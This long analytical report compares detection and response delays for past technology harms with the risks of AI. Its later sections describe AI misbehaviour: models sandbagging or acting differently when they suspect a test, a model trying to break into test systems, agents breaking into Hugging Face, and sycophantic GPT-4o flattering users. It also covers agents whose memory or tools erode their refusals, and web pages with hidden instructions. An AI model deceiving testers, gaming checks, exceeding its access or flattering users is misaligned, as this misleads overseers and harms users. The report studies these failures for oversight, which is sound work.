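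The harms of social media are still not fully understood or controlled. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, released internal research in which some teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that social media might harm young people's mental health, though researchers still disagree about how much harm it does. Families, school districts and state governments in the United States have sued the largest companies, and these suits could make internal documents public, as the tobacco cases did. Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms in December 2025, but one year is too short to tell whether the ban is effective.

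### The delays side by side

The delays below are in years. Several dates are approximate, and choosing the year of "effective control" takes some judgement.

| Technology and harm | First wide use | First credible warning | Effective control | Detection delay | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (asbestosis) | 1879 | 1898 | 1999, British ban | 19 | 101 |
| Asbestos (mesothelioma) | 1879 | 1960 | 1999, British ban | 81 | 39 |
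| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 1925 | 1970s, phase-out begins | 0 | about 50 |
| Cigarettes (lung cancer) | about 1910 | 1950 | 1998, US settlement | about 40 | 48 |
| CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | about 40 | 13 |
| DES | late 1940s | 1971 | 1971, US warning to doctors | about 24 | under 1 |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | 1961, German withdrawal | 4 | under 1 |
| Social media (teenagers' mental health) | 2006 | 2021 or earlier | none yet | 15 or less | 5 or more so far |

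Some of these figures depend heavily on the end date chosen. Counting the 1931 rules as effective control of asbestosis would shorten the response delay from 101 years to 33, and counting the 1966 packet warning as effective control of smoking would shorten the delay for cigarettes to 16. One could also argue that smoking is still not effectively controlled, since it still kills many people. For asbestos, the start of mining only approximates the start of wide use, especially as the blue and brown varieties came later.

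Even after these adjustments, most of the delay for CFCs, DES and thalidomide came before the warning, and governments or companies acted fairly quickly once they had it. For asbestosis and leaded petrol, most of it came after the warning. The European Environment Agency distinguishes "societal ignorance", when nobody has the knowledge, from "institutional ignorance", when somebody has it but the decision-makers do not. Neither term quite fits the tobacco companies, which knew about the harm and worked to keep others unsure of it.

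Most of the 14 cases in the 2001 volume involve some institutional ignorance, but according to its preface, a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. Ignorance explains why nobody regulated CFCs in 1950, but not why British inspectors hardly enforced the asbestos rules after 1931. Past disasters alone are therefore weak evidence that nobody can foresee the harms of AI.

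Long delays in controlling a harmful technology can greatly increase the number of victims. The Dutch health ministry expected 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a ban in 1965, when experts already accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of them compared with the actual ban in 1993. Greenpeace campaigns on such issues, so the estimate deserves some caution, but even half that number would mean the 28-year delay harmed 17,000 people.

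### The trouble with studying disasters

Almost all these cases are famous because they went badly. Books about late lessons seldom cover technologies whose makers noticed a fault in the first year and corrected it. The average delay in the table is therefore a poor estimate of the average for all technologies, and is probably too long.

Most of the European Environment Agency's cases are "false negatives", in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The agency says an editorial team chose the topics for the 2013 volume with advice from several groups, including the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy that the asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff helped to found. The team also looked for authors who had been closely involved in the subjects. In 2001 the agency had acknowledged that most of its authors had taken part in the events and held strong views. Greenberg, for example,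 had helped set up the first British register of mesothelioma cases. Such people know the evidence unusually well, but many had spent years arguing that the authorities should have listened sooner.

Hindsight also makes good warnings look more obvious than they were. Deane's report of 1898 covered four dusty trades, and inspectors, doctors and campaigners must have raised the alarm about many other things that decade. To judge whether officials should have acted on her report, we would need to know how often warnings of that quality turned out to be right, and nobody kept count. Leaving out harms that nobody has yet recognised makes the average delay look too short, and nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the opposite one.

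### New medicines as a fairer sample

A better method is to choose a group of products before knowing how they turned out and follow all of them. Downing, Shah and colleagues did this in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017). They followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010 until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted FDA safety communications, added boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and market withdrawals over safety concerns as safety events.

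Seventy-one of the drugs, or 32 per cent, had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for a quarter of the affected drugs it was six years or more. Events were nearly four times as frequent among psychiatric drugs as among those in the comparison group, and were also more frequent among drugs the FDA had approved through its accelerated route or close to a deadline.

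Companies had already tested these products on people under a regulator's supervision. But most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to an account of the study by MDedge, a medical news service. Such trials will usually miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, or one that takes two years to develop. Testing before release and monitoring afterwards find different problems, and even a regulator that does both learns about some dangers years later.

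The results are also less alarming than the cases in the table. Two-thirds of the drugs had no safety event, and only three of the 123 events that Downing and colleagues counted were withdrawals. The rest were warnings, which let doctors keep using a drug with more care. *How safe are new drugs* traced 528 medicines approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 and found that 22, about 4 per cent, left the market. The median of 4.2 years runs until the regulator acted, so it includes any time between the first reports from doctors and the official decision, as well as the time taken to detect the harm. It leaves out drugs whose dangers nobody had found by 2017.

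The more recent *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 69 per cent of 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This share is higher than the one Downing and colleagues found, but most of the actions were additions to the ordinary list of warnings, which they did not count. Under their narrower definition, the share would be at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23 per cent. The recorded rate of new harms therefore depends heavily on how serious a harm must be to be counted.

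### False alarms

Governments that act on every early warning will sometimes restrict harmless things, and critics of precaution have long said that this happens often. While preparing its first volume, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for examples but received no suitable ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched systematically for cases, reviewing the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged cases, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation.

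A case counted as a false alarm only if the authorities had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met this test. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return, but the disease did not. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin because officials believed it caused cancer in people. The FDA was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

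The swine flu decision was more reasonable than its outcome suggests. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain that resembled the flu of 1918, and one died. Every new strain scientists had identified until then had caused a major epidemic. The vaccination programme's budget was $135 million, while the 1968 pandemic had cost $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 Americans. Counting only the money, the programme was worth its budget if it had at least roughly a one in 29 chance of preventing a repeat of 1968. But the epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the campaign led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials thought distributing it would then take too long, and the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

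Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precaution. However, their count of four false alarms in 88 cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests. In another third the science was still unsettled, and some of those may yet prove harmless. Their definition of a false alarm also excludes alarms that did damage without leading to regulation. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine and large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner class this as an "unregulated alarm", which fits their definition, but it left more children unprotected against measles.

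The figure of 4 in 88 is also not the rate at which precaution goes wrong. Finding that rate would require collecting every precautionary rule that governments adopted in some period and counting how many proved unnecessary, much as Downing and colleagues did with drugs. The harm from a needless rule is also harder to see than the harm from a missing one. Doctors can diagnose people harmed by asbestos, but nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from a product that never came to market. The European Environment Agency acknowledged in its 2001 conclusions that too much precaution can lead to lost innovation and lost lines of research.

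### Risks that people managed well

Bommasani and colleagues add everyday examples to Parson's list of successes, which includes civil aviation, nuclear power and early recombinant DNA research. Building codes set detailed rules for the height of stairs and the strength of walls, but they have not stopped builders from putting up houses. American pesticide regulators re-evaluate products as the science changes and can grant exemptions in an emergency. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and by 1968 the US government required belts in all new cars. By official estimates, belts have saved over 8,900 American lives a year in the past four decades. In 1984, a poll found that 65 per cent of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

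People disagree about whether nuclear power belongs among the successes. Some critics of precaution consider it over-regulated, and blame the fear that followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 for leaving the United States dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders for new reactors had begun to fall sharply before the accident, mostly because of rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity. Their reply appeared in a 2013 volume that treats Chernobyl and Fukushima as warnings. An official American study of 1975 had estimated the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between one in 250 and one in 25,000 per reactor per year of operation, without accounting for human error. Because that range is so wide, a few decades without a disaster in one country cannot show whether its regulators were skilful or lucky.

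### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI developers know more about their products than anyone else, as asbestos and tobacco companies did about theirs. When Selikoff wanted to study workers at an asbestos plant in the 1960s, he could not get the company's records, so he used trade union records instead. He found that 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure had asbestosis. Researchers studying the effects of long chatbot conversations on people have a similar problem, because the companies hold the records of those conversations. In principle, these records could make harm from AI much quicker to detect than harm from asbestos dust, which left no record of how much each person had breathed. This would require the companies to study the records honestly or let others do so.

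Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of behaving like tobacco companies. They point out that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, which commit them to specific precautions if a model reaches certain levels of capability. It is not yet clear whether the companies will keep these commitments. The tobacco and oil cases show that a company can know about a danger and deny it for decades, and that voluntary disclosure is a poor safeguard when telling the truth would cost the company a lot of money. This is a reason for independent checks on AI companies, whatever one thinks of the people now running them.

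The latency lacuna may be an even closer parallel to AI. A study of a chatbot's effects on its users might take two years, and the developer will have replaced the model several times before the results are published. The developer can then say, perhaps truthfully, that the new version is much safer, just as factory owners said of their cleaner workshops. Researchers would have to start again with the new version, and their findings might never catch up with the model in use.

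### Where it fails

Asbestos stays the same after sale. The fibres people breathed in 1960 were the same kind as those from 1900, so doctors could combine cases from different decades and factories to learn about a single hazard. But someone who has used one companion app for three years may have talked to a series of different models under the same name. If she becomes ill, doctors will find it harder to tell which models contributed.

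Software is also much easier to repair or withdraw than asbestos, which remains in buildings long after it is sold. A British surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47 after breathing dust from damaged pipe insulation in a London hospital's tunnels as a student and trainee between 1966 and 1973. His family received £1.15 million in compensation in 2000. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within hours. This could greatly shorten the response delay but not the detection delay, because somebody has to recognise the harm before anyone decides to switch the chatbot off.

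Software makers sometimes lose control of what they release. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a program that was supposed to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself far more than he had intended, he could not stop it, and within a day it had compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines. Bommasani and colleagues use the episode to show how early design choices last. Experts had been writing about the poor security of computer systems since the 1970s, but the engineers who built the internet had designed it for a small community who trusted one another, and many of its weaknesses remained after it became a commercial network. A developer can turn off a chatbot it runs itself, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that others have downloaded, just as Morris could not recall his program and nobody could recall CFCs from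 the upper atmosphere.

AI also spreads faster than any of the older technologies. Asbestos production grew for most of a century, and doctors could observe the first factory workers long before asbestos was in most buildings. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. In early December 2026, ChatGPT was four years old, slightly younger than the median new drug in Downing and colleagues' study was at its first safety event.

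## Controlled experiments: tests before release and agents that learn during use

Researchers can experiment on an AI model before the public uses it, whereas historians can study a technology's harms only after they have happened. Researchers can copy a model, change one thing in the copy and ask both versions the same questions. Such experiments are well suited to testing whether developers miss harms before release and whether systems become less safe during use. They reveal little about how long people take to notice a harm, because the experimenters are looking for it from the start.

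### How a test before release works

A tester picks a possible harm, such as bad medical advice, and a task to stand in for it, such as 500 questions from a medical exam. The model answers each question, often several times because its answers can vary. A person, a simple program or another AI model marks the answers. The developer compares the score with an earlier model's score, or with a limit it set in advance, and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies and governments partly rely on such results to make important release decisions.

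A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks given to many models. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the model they are testing. A red team can find failures that no benchmark covers, but its results depend on who is in it, how many attempts it makes and how much access the developer allows. Red teams often miss faults, so failing to find any is weak evidence that a model is safe.

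Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure how it tends to behave. A model that could write a computer virus but always refuses would look dangerous on the first kind of test and safe on the second. A developer needs both results, because someone may later find a way around the refusals.

### Measuring a stand-in for harm

Most AI tests measure how often a model gives wrong or unsafe answers, whereas a drug trial measures how many patients fall ill. The AI test results therefore have to be interpreted by someone who argues that they predict harm to people, and who may overestimate or underestimate that harm. A model can sometimes find the right option in a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which makes it look more able than it is. Testing the most dangerous skills directly might require the model to do part of the dangerous work, such as a step in developing a weapon,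 so testers may have to use a safer but less informative task.

A high average score can also hide failures that matter in daily use. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are random, it will be right five times in a row only 86 per cent of the time. A hospital that asks it 1,000 questions of the same kind should expect about 30 wrong answers.

Testers also struggle to keep up with the models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models' abilities in AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

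Estimates of the time horizon have become less precise as the models have improved. Timing a task that takes a person several days means paying someone to do it, so METR has few long tasks and has guessed the times for many of them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate for a model released two and a half months earlier was about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was near the limit of what the test could measure, so the test could hardly distinguish it from a much stronger model.

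METR has since added longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do work that cannot be checked automatically.

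The same ceiling affects tests for dangerous abilities. If a model passes nearly every test a developer can devise, the developer knows the model's ability is at least that high, but not how much higher it might be. The developer can still add safeguards as if the ability were dangerous, as several companies did over biological weapons in 2025.

### Uses that no test covers

Under safety standards for ordinary products, the maker should state what the product is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult for general-purpose AI because what a model can do depends on how people phrase their requests, which tools they connect to it and what other software surrounds it. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not list possible misuses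 systematically.

Testing every combination of uses soon becomes impractical, even for a modest range. A developer that wanted to test 100 kinds of task in 50 languages with 20 kinds of user would face 100,000 combinations, and connecting the system to tools would add more. The developer therefore has to test a small sample, and it will tend to choose the uses it has already thought of.

The experiment on warm language models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence of the evaluation gap, illustrates a harm that depends on how people use a model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took chatbot replies from real conversations with people and instructed GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models of different sizes on the rewritten replies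 and asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, medicine and conspiracy theories.

In one illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points on plain questions, 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The paper's summary gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, but most of its averages are below that range or near the bottom of it. Even an increase of 7.4 points is substantial, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent depending on the task.

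Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether something other than warmth could explain the errors. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these did about as well as the original models or better. Warm models gave shorter answers, but most of the effect remained after adjusting for length. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. They also scored about the same on a standard test of broad knowledge and one of mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

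A developer that ran only those two standard tests would have missed the problem. But the questions that exposed it also came from widely used test sets, and a developer that compared the two versions on the medical questions would have seen the error rate rise by 8.6 points, even with no mention of the user's feelings. The experiment is therefore better evidence that developers can choose the wrong test than that no test would have worked. The extra errors with sad users are stronger evidence of a gap in what standard tests cover, because their questions seldom come from someone who is upset.

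In two of the models, the researchers also produced a similar but less consistent effect without training, by adding a standing instruction to be warm. When users stated false beliefs, this instruction raised errors by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other. A company that builds a companion app on another developer's model can add such an instruction after the model's release, and the developer's tests will not have covered it.

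It is unclear how large the effect is in commercial products. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), notes that large companies may use more sophisticated training that better balances warmth and accuracy. It also argues that the experiment may understate the problem, because the test questions had clear answers and the training conversations were less intimate than those on companion apps. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to agree with users.

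### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model can pick up signs that its situation is artificial. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers describe a model as suspecting a test when this reasoning mentions the possibility. In some experiments, models have also shown "sandbagging", which means doing worse on a test than they could.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise certain tasks as tests and behave differently on them than on similar tasks in real use. This makes good results harder to trust, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Bad results are less affected, since a model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test may well do so in real use.

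If tests before release are unreliable, developers can watch the system more closely once it is in use. A common method is to have an AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning, so that the model can stop the agent before it does harm. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AISI's tests before release indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Developers may therefore be losing some of their ability to catch failures in use while their tests before release become less informative.

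Models also sometimes cheat on tests. AISI once made a mistake setting up a cybersecurity test that left it impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the systems running the test. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI uses an automated monitor to detect cheating and treats the monitor's counts as minimums because it may miss some cases.

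Undetected cheating inflates capability scores and can make a test dangerous to outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. A test just before release would come too late to prevent harm at that stage.

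### A trial that answered its question

Controlled experiments can answer some questions about harm before it occurs. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory to test whether AI models helped them complete a core set of biology tasks. The models, which were available in mid-2025, made no significant difference.

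This is stronger evidence than a score on a biology exam because the researchers measured what people managed to do in the lab. A model may describe a procedure perfectly to someone who then contaminates the sample. Because participants were randomly assigned, the groups should have been similar in skill at the start, so a large difference between them would probably have come from the AI.

The models may have helped even though the result was not statistically significant. If the trial had two equal groups and about half of one group succeeded, the other group's success rate would have to differ by about 16 percentage points to be significant, so the trial could easily miss a smaller benefit. The tasks were also a stand-in for the harm, since no ethical trial could ask people to make a weapon.

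The result applies only to the models that the novices used. METR's longest time horizon more than doubled in early 2026 alone. That figure comes from software tasks, so it does not show that models have improved equally at helping people in a biology laboratory. Still, researchers cannot assume that a newer model would give the same result, the way doctors can assume that a new batch of a drug will behave like the last one. They would have to repeat the trial with newer models.

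The trial also illustrates the evidence dilemma. Companies had to decide in 2025 whether to add safeguards against misuse in biology, before the results came out in February 2026. The results make the danger from those models look smaller than some people feared, but they do not make the earlier caution unreasonable.

### How an agent can become less safe

These tests all examine a system at one moment, but some agents keep changing while people use them, because they store notes on past tasks, write programs for later use or train on their own attempts. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied whether such changes make agents less safe. They use "misevolution" to mean a loss of safety that comes from an agent's own learning, memory or tool-making, and they looked for it in agents' models, memory, tools and workflows (the sequences of steps they follow).

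The model changes when an agent trains itself. One model wrote its own programming exercises and learned from its attempts to solve them. Researchers tested its safety every ten training steps for 200 steps and found a gradual decline, even though the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, which operated a computer by itself, at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After it trained itself on increasingly difficult tasks, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

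Memory can affect an agent's behaviour without changing the model. One agent spent three rounds solving software problems and summarised the strategies that had worked. When given these summaries and asked to write harmful code, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests, down from 99.4 per cent without them. It did what was asked in 20.6 per cent of cases, up from 0.6 per cent, and in the remaining quarter it neither refused nor did what was asked. Some of the change might come from having extra text to read rather than from the lessons in that text, because the agent was compared with a version that had no summaries.

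In a separate experiment, researchers gave seven leading models records of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The records showed certain actions earning good feedback, and the researchers then tested the models on cases where repeating those actions would be wrong. One medical agent had learned that reassurance pleased patients, so it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Several of the best models chose the harmful action in more than 60 per cent of the 40 cases, while none did so without the records. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the experiment shows how models respond to a misleading history, but not how often an agent would acquire one.

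Tools create a different problem because a program that is safe for one task may be unsafe for another. In one example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical data, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. In 25 pairs of tasks based on known security weaknesses, agents built on eight models acted unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of the second tasks. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the most cautious of six models rejected only 7.3 per cent of them.

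That last result is weak evidence of change, because an agent that cannot recognise malicious code today probably could not do so when it was new. The danger grows during use only because the agent collects more outside code.

The workflow experiment gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. An automated method rearranged an agent's steps over 20 rounds to improve its programming, then kept the arrangement that performed best. Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The chosen arrangement produced three answers and selected one. This looked harmless, but the selecting step tended to favour more detailed answers, and when the request was for harmful code, those were often more harmful.

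Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix for each route. They gave the self-trained model a short round of safety training and told the agent with a memory to treat its notes as references instead of rules. They told agents to check outside code for danger, and added an instruction to consider safety to the workflow's selection step. The table gives their results in percentages, and higher is safer in every row.

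| What changed | Safety measure | Before | After | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | above 62.75 | 59.5 | 62.75 |
| Memory | Refusals to write harmful code | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Tools | Refusals to adopt malicious code (most cautious model) | no earlier score | 7.3 | 69.0 |
| Workflow | Refusals to write harmful code | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

None of the fixes restored an agent's original level of safety. But they were simple first attempts, mostly a sentence or two of instructions, so better methods might still work.

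### A sudden change during use

The researchers also followed one customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated conversations, testing it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable at first, then fell sharply in the test at round 60. The records showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

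The experiment used only ten test requests at a time in one simulated setting, so it is weak evidence of how often sudden changes occur. It still suggests a problem for regulators who want developers to test their agents every few months. Regular tests would probably catch the slow decline in the self-trained models, but this agent would have passed at round 50 and been unsafe ten rounds later. A developer might do better to test an agent whenever its memory changes significantly, or to limit in advance what it can do, such as by requiring a person to approve large refunds.

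### Newer models and an opposite result

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 newer models. Without misleading records, all but one of the models behaved safely in every customer service case, and that one failed in one case in ten. With the records, ten of the 11 models behaved unsafely in 90 to 100 per cent of customer service cases. The other, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made no unsafe choice in any of the four fields, with or without the records.

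The sales results are harder to interpret because most models already behaved unsafely in 40 to 80 per cent of the sales cases before they had any records, so only part of their later failure came from memory. The four fields had 40 cases in total, so a single case could change a field's score by ten points.

Agents also remained poor at handling tools. They reused their own tools unsafely in 24 to 56 per cent of cases and adopted malicious outside code in 82 to 95 per cent. A safety reminder cut the adoption of malicious code from 95 to under 3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but barely changed it for two other models. Reminders about memory helped some models in some fields and made a few worse.

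These results confirm the earlier findings on newer models, but they are not an independent replication. Several of the same people at the Shanghai AI Laboratory worked on both studies, and the second used much the same cases and again relied on an AI model as the judge. A team that wrote its own cases could test how much the results depend on this set.

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which agents changed themselves without becoming less safe. They let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent's basic instructions in a file the agent can edit. Some agents rewrote this file in response to what they read, although those that started with strict safety instructions rarely did.

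The researchers then gave four models the file that one agent had rewritten. They tested each model on 30 web pages with hidden instructions, such as a command to hand over passwords or other private data. With the rewritten file, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the most vulnerable model, and from 7 to 4 for another. For the other two, it fell from 11 to 10 and from 1 to 0.

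The agents may have improved because they picked up good security habits on Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. They might have picked up bad habits on a network full of scams. The experiment lasted only two days and used only open-weight models. It measured only resistance to hidden instructions, so the agents could have become less safe in ways that weren't measured. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that an agent that rewrites its own instructions must get worse.

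### How often failures happen in real use

The experimenters chose situations likely to expose a weakness, so these percentages do not estimate how often people come to harm. The 25 tool tests each targeted a known security flaw, and every agent in the memory tests had a misleading history. An agent that fails in nine out of ten such cases may rarely encounter one in ordinary work.

Suppose a company's agents handle a million customer requests a year and grant an improper refund in 90 per cent of the cases where their memory misleads them. If memory misleads them in one request in 1,000, they will grant 900 improper refunds a year. If it misleads them in one in 100,000, they will grant nine. An experiment can measure the 90 per cent rate but not how often memory misleads the agents, because that depends on the company's customers and on what its agents have stored. The company may also catch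 some of the errors before it pays the refunds.

Failure rates measured in the laboratory can also be too low. An agent may work for months, while the longest memory experiment lasted 100 rounds. Real attackers adapt when a method fails, and some users are in circumstances no tester has imagined. Estimating how often failures occur in real use would require examining a random sample of the companies' records of conversations and tasks, including those that drew no complaint.

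## Observed cases: systems that behaved or changed unexpectedly after release

Companies rarely let outsiders randomly sample their records, so most of what the public knows about failures in real use comes from individual cases. These cases usually become public because a company admits a fault or someone outside notices one.

A system can behave differently after release for four reasons. The developer may update the model. Other people may give the system tools, memory or more computing power without changing the model. Users may put it to new uses. Many systems may also interact and together do things that none of them did when tested alone. The misevolution experiments reproduced some of these changes in the laboratory.

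People call all these changes "unpredictable", a word that covers three different situations. Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the event with the knowledge of the time, as with the ozone hole before 1974. Sometimes a person did foresee it but the authorities took no notice, as when Lucy Deane reported on asbestos. Sometimes people know that a type of event happens but not when or in what form the next one will come, as insurers do with house fires. A regulator can do little about an event nobody could foresee except limit the damage in a general way, but it can require companies to follow up warnings or prepare for known types of failure.

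### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and by the next day every user had it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version gave responses aimed at pleasing users. As well as flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

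The update combined several adjustments meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and recent data. In post-training, OpenAI rewards a model's answers based on several signals, such as whether they are correct and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

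Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it with standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and ran safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of ChatGPT users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The test results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new model.

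That trial was a poor way to detect flattery because people tend to enjoy being flattered. The thumbs-up signal had the same bias, so OpenAI was checking the model with much the same measure that had helped cause the problem.

Some of the expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back over these comments, but released it because the trial users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The testers were worried about the model's tone and style, though, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. Other staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for it.

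OpenAI monitored early use of the update for two days, and by Sunday users' feedback and its own data had convinced it that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The detection delay was therefore about three days and the response delay about two, compared with decades for most of the older technologies. Finding out whether the behaviour had injured anyone's mental health would have taken far longer than recognising the behaviour.

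OpenAI had foreseen this type of failure and written a rule against it, but had not tested whether the model obeyed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its "Spec", the document that sets out how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI did not predict that these particular adjustments would produce sycophancy when combined, and it expected the change to be so subtle that it did not announce it in advance.

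Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI. Its claim that it overruled its own testers is believable, because it had little reason to invent it. Outsiders cannot check how strongly the testers objected or who decided against them. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy, treat personality and reliability problems as grounds for stopping a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when metrics are good. Requiring developers to test for every fault their own guidelines forbid would have had a fair chance of catching the sycophancy.

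### More ability from the same model

People can make a released model more capable without building a new one. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results for techniques that developers and others apply after the initial training. One technique is to fine-tune a model to use a web browser, and another is to have it write several answers and pick the best. To compare the techniques, they estimated how much computing power the initial training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For most techniques it was more than five times the original amount, and for some it was more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

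These estimates come from separate studies that used different tests, so the gains cannot be added together, and a technique that improves arithmetic may do nothing for writing. They still show how cheaply someone other than the developer could make a model much more capable than it was when the developer tested it.

Using more computing power when running a model can have a similar effect. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the model o1 solved an average of 74 per cent of problems on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, when it made one attempt at each. It solved 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a separate program chose the best of 1,000. The exam is no longer hard for leading models, but the comparison is unusually clean because the model was the same each time. A developer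 that tested only single attempts would have underestimated what a customer could achieve by paying for more computing power.

The gain from post-training was even larger, but harder to isolate. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length before answering, solved 12 per cent of the same problems. The gap between 12 and 74 per cent comes partly from the training and partly from the extra computing that long reasoning uses.

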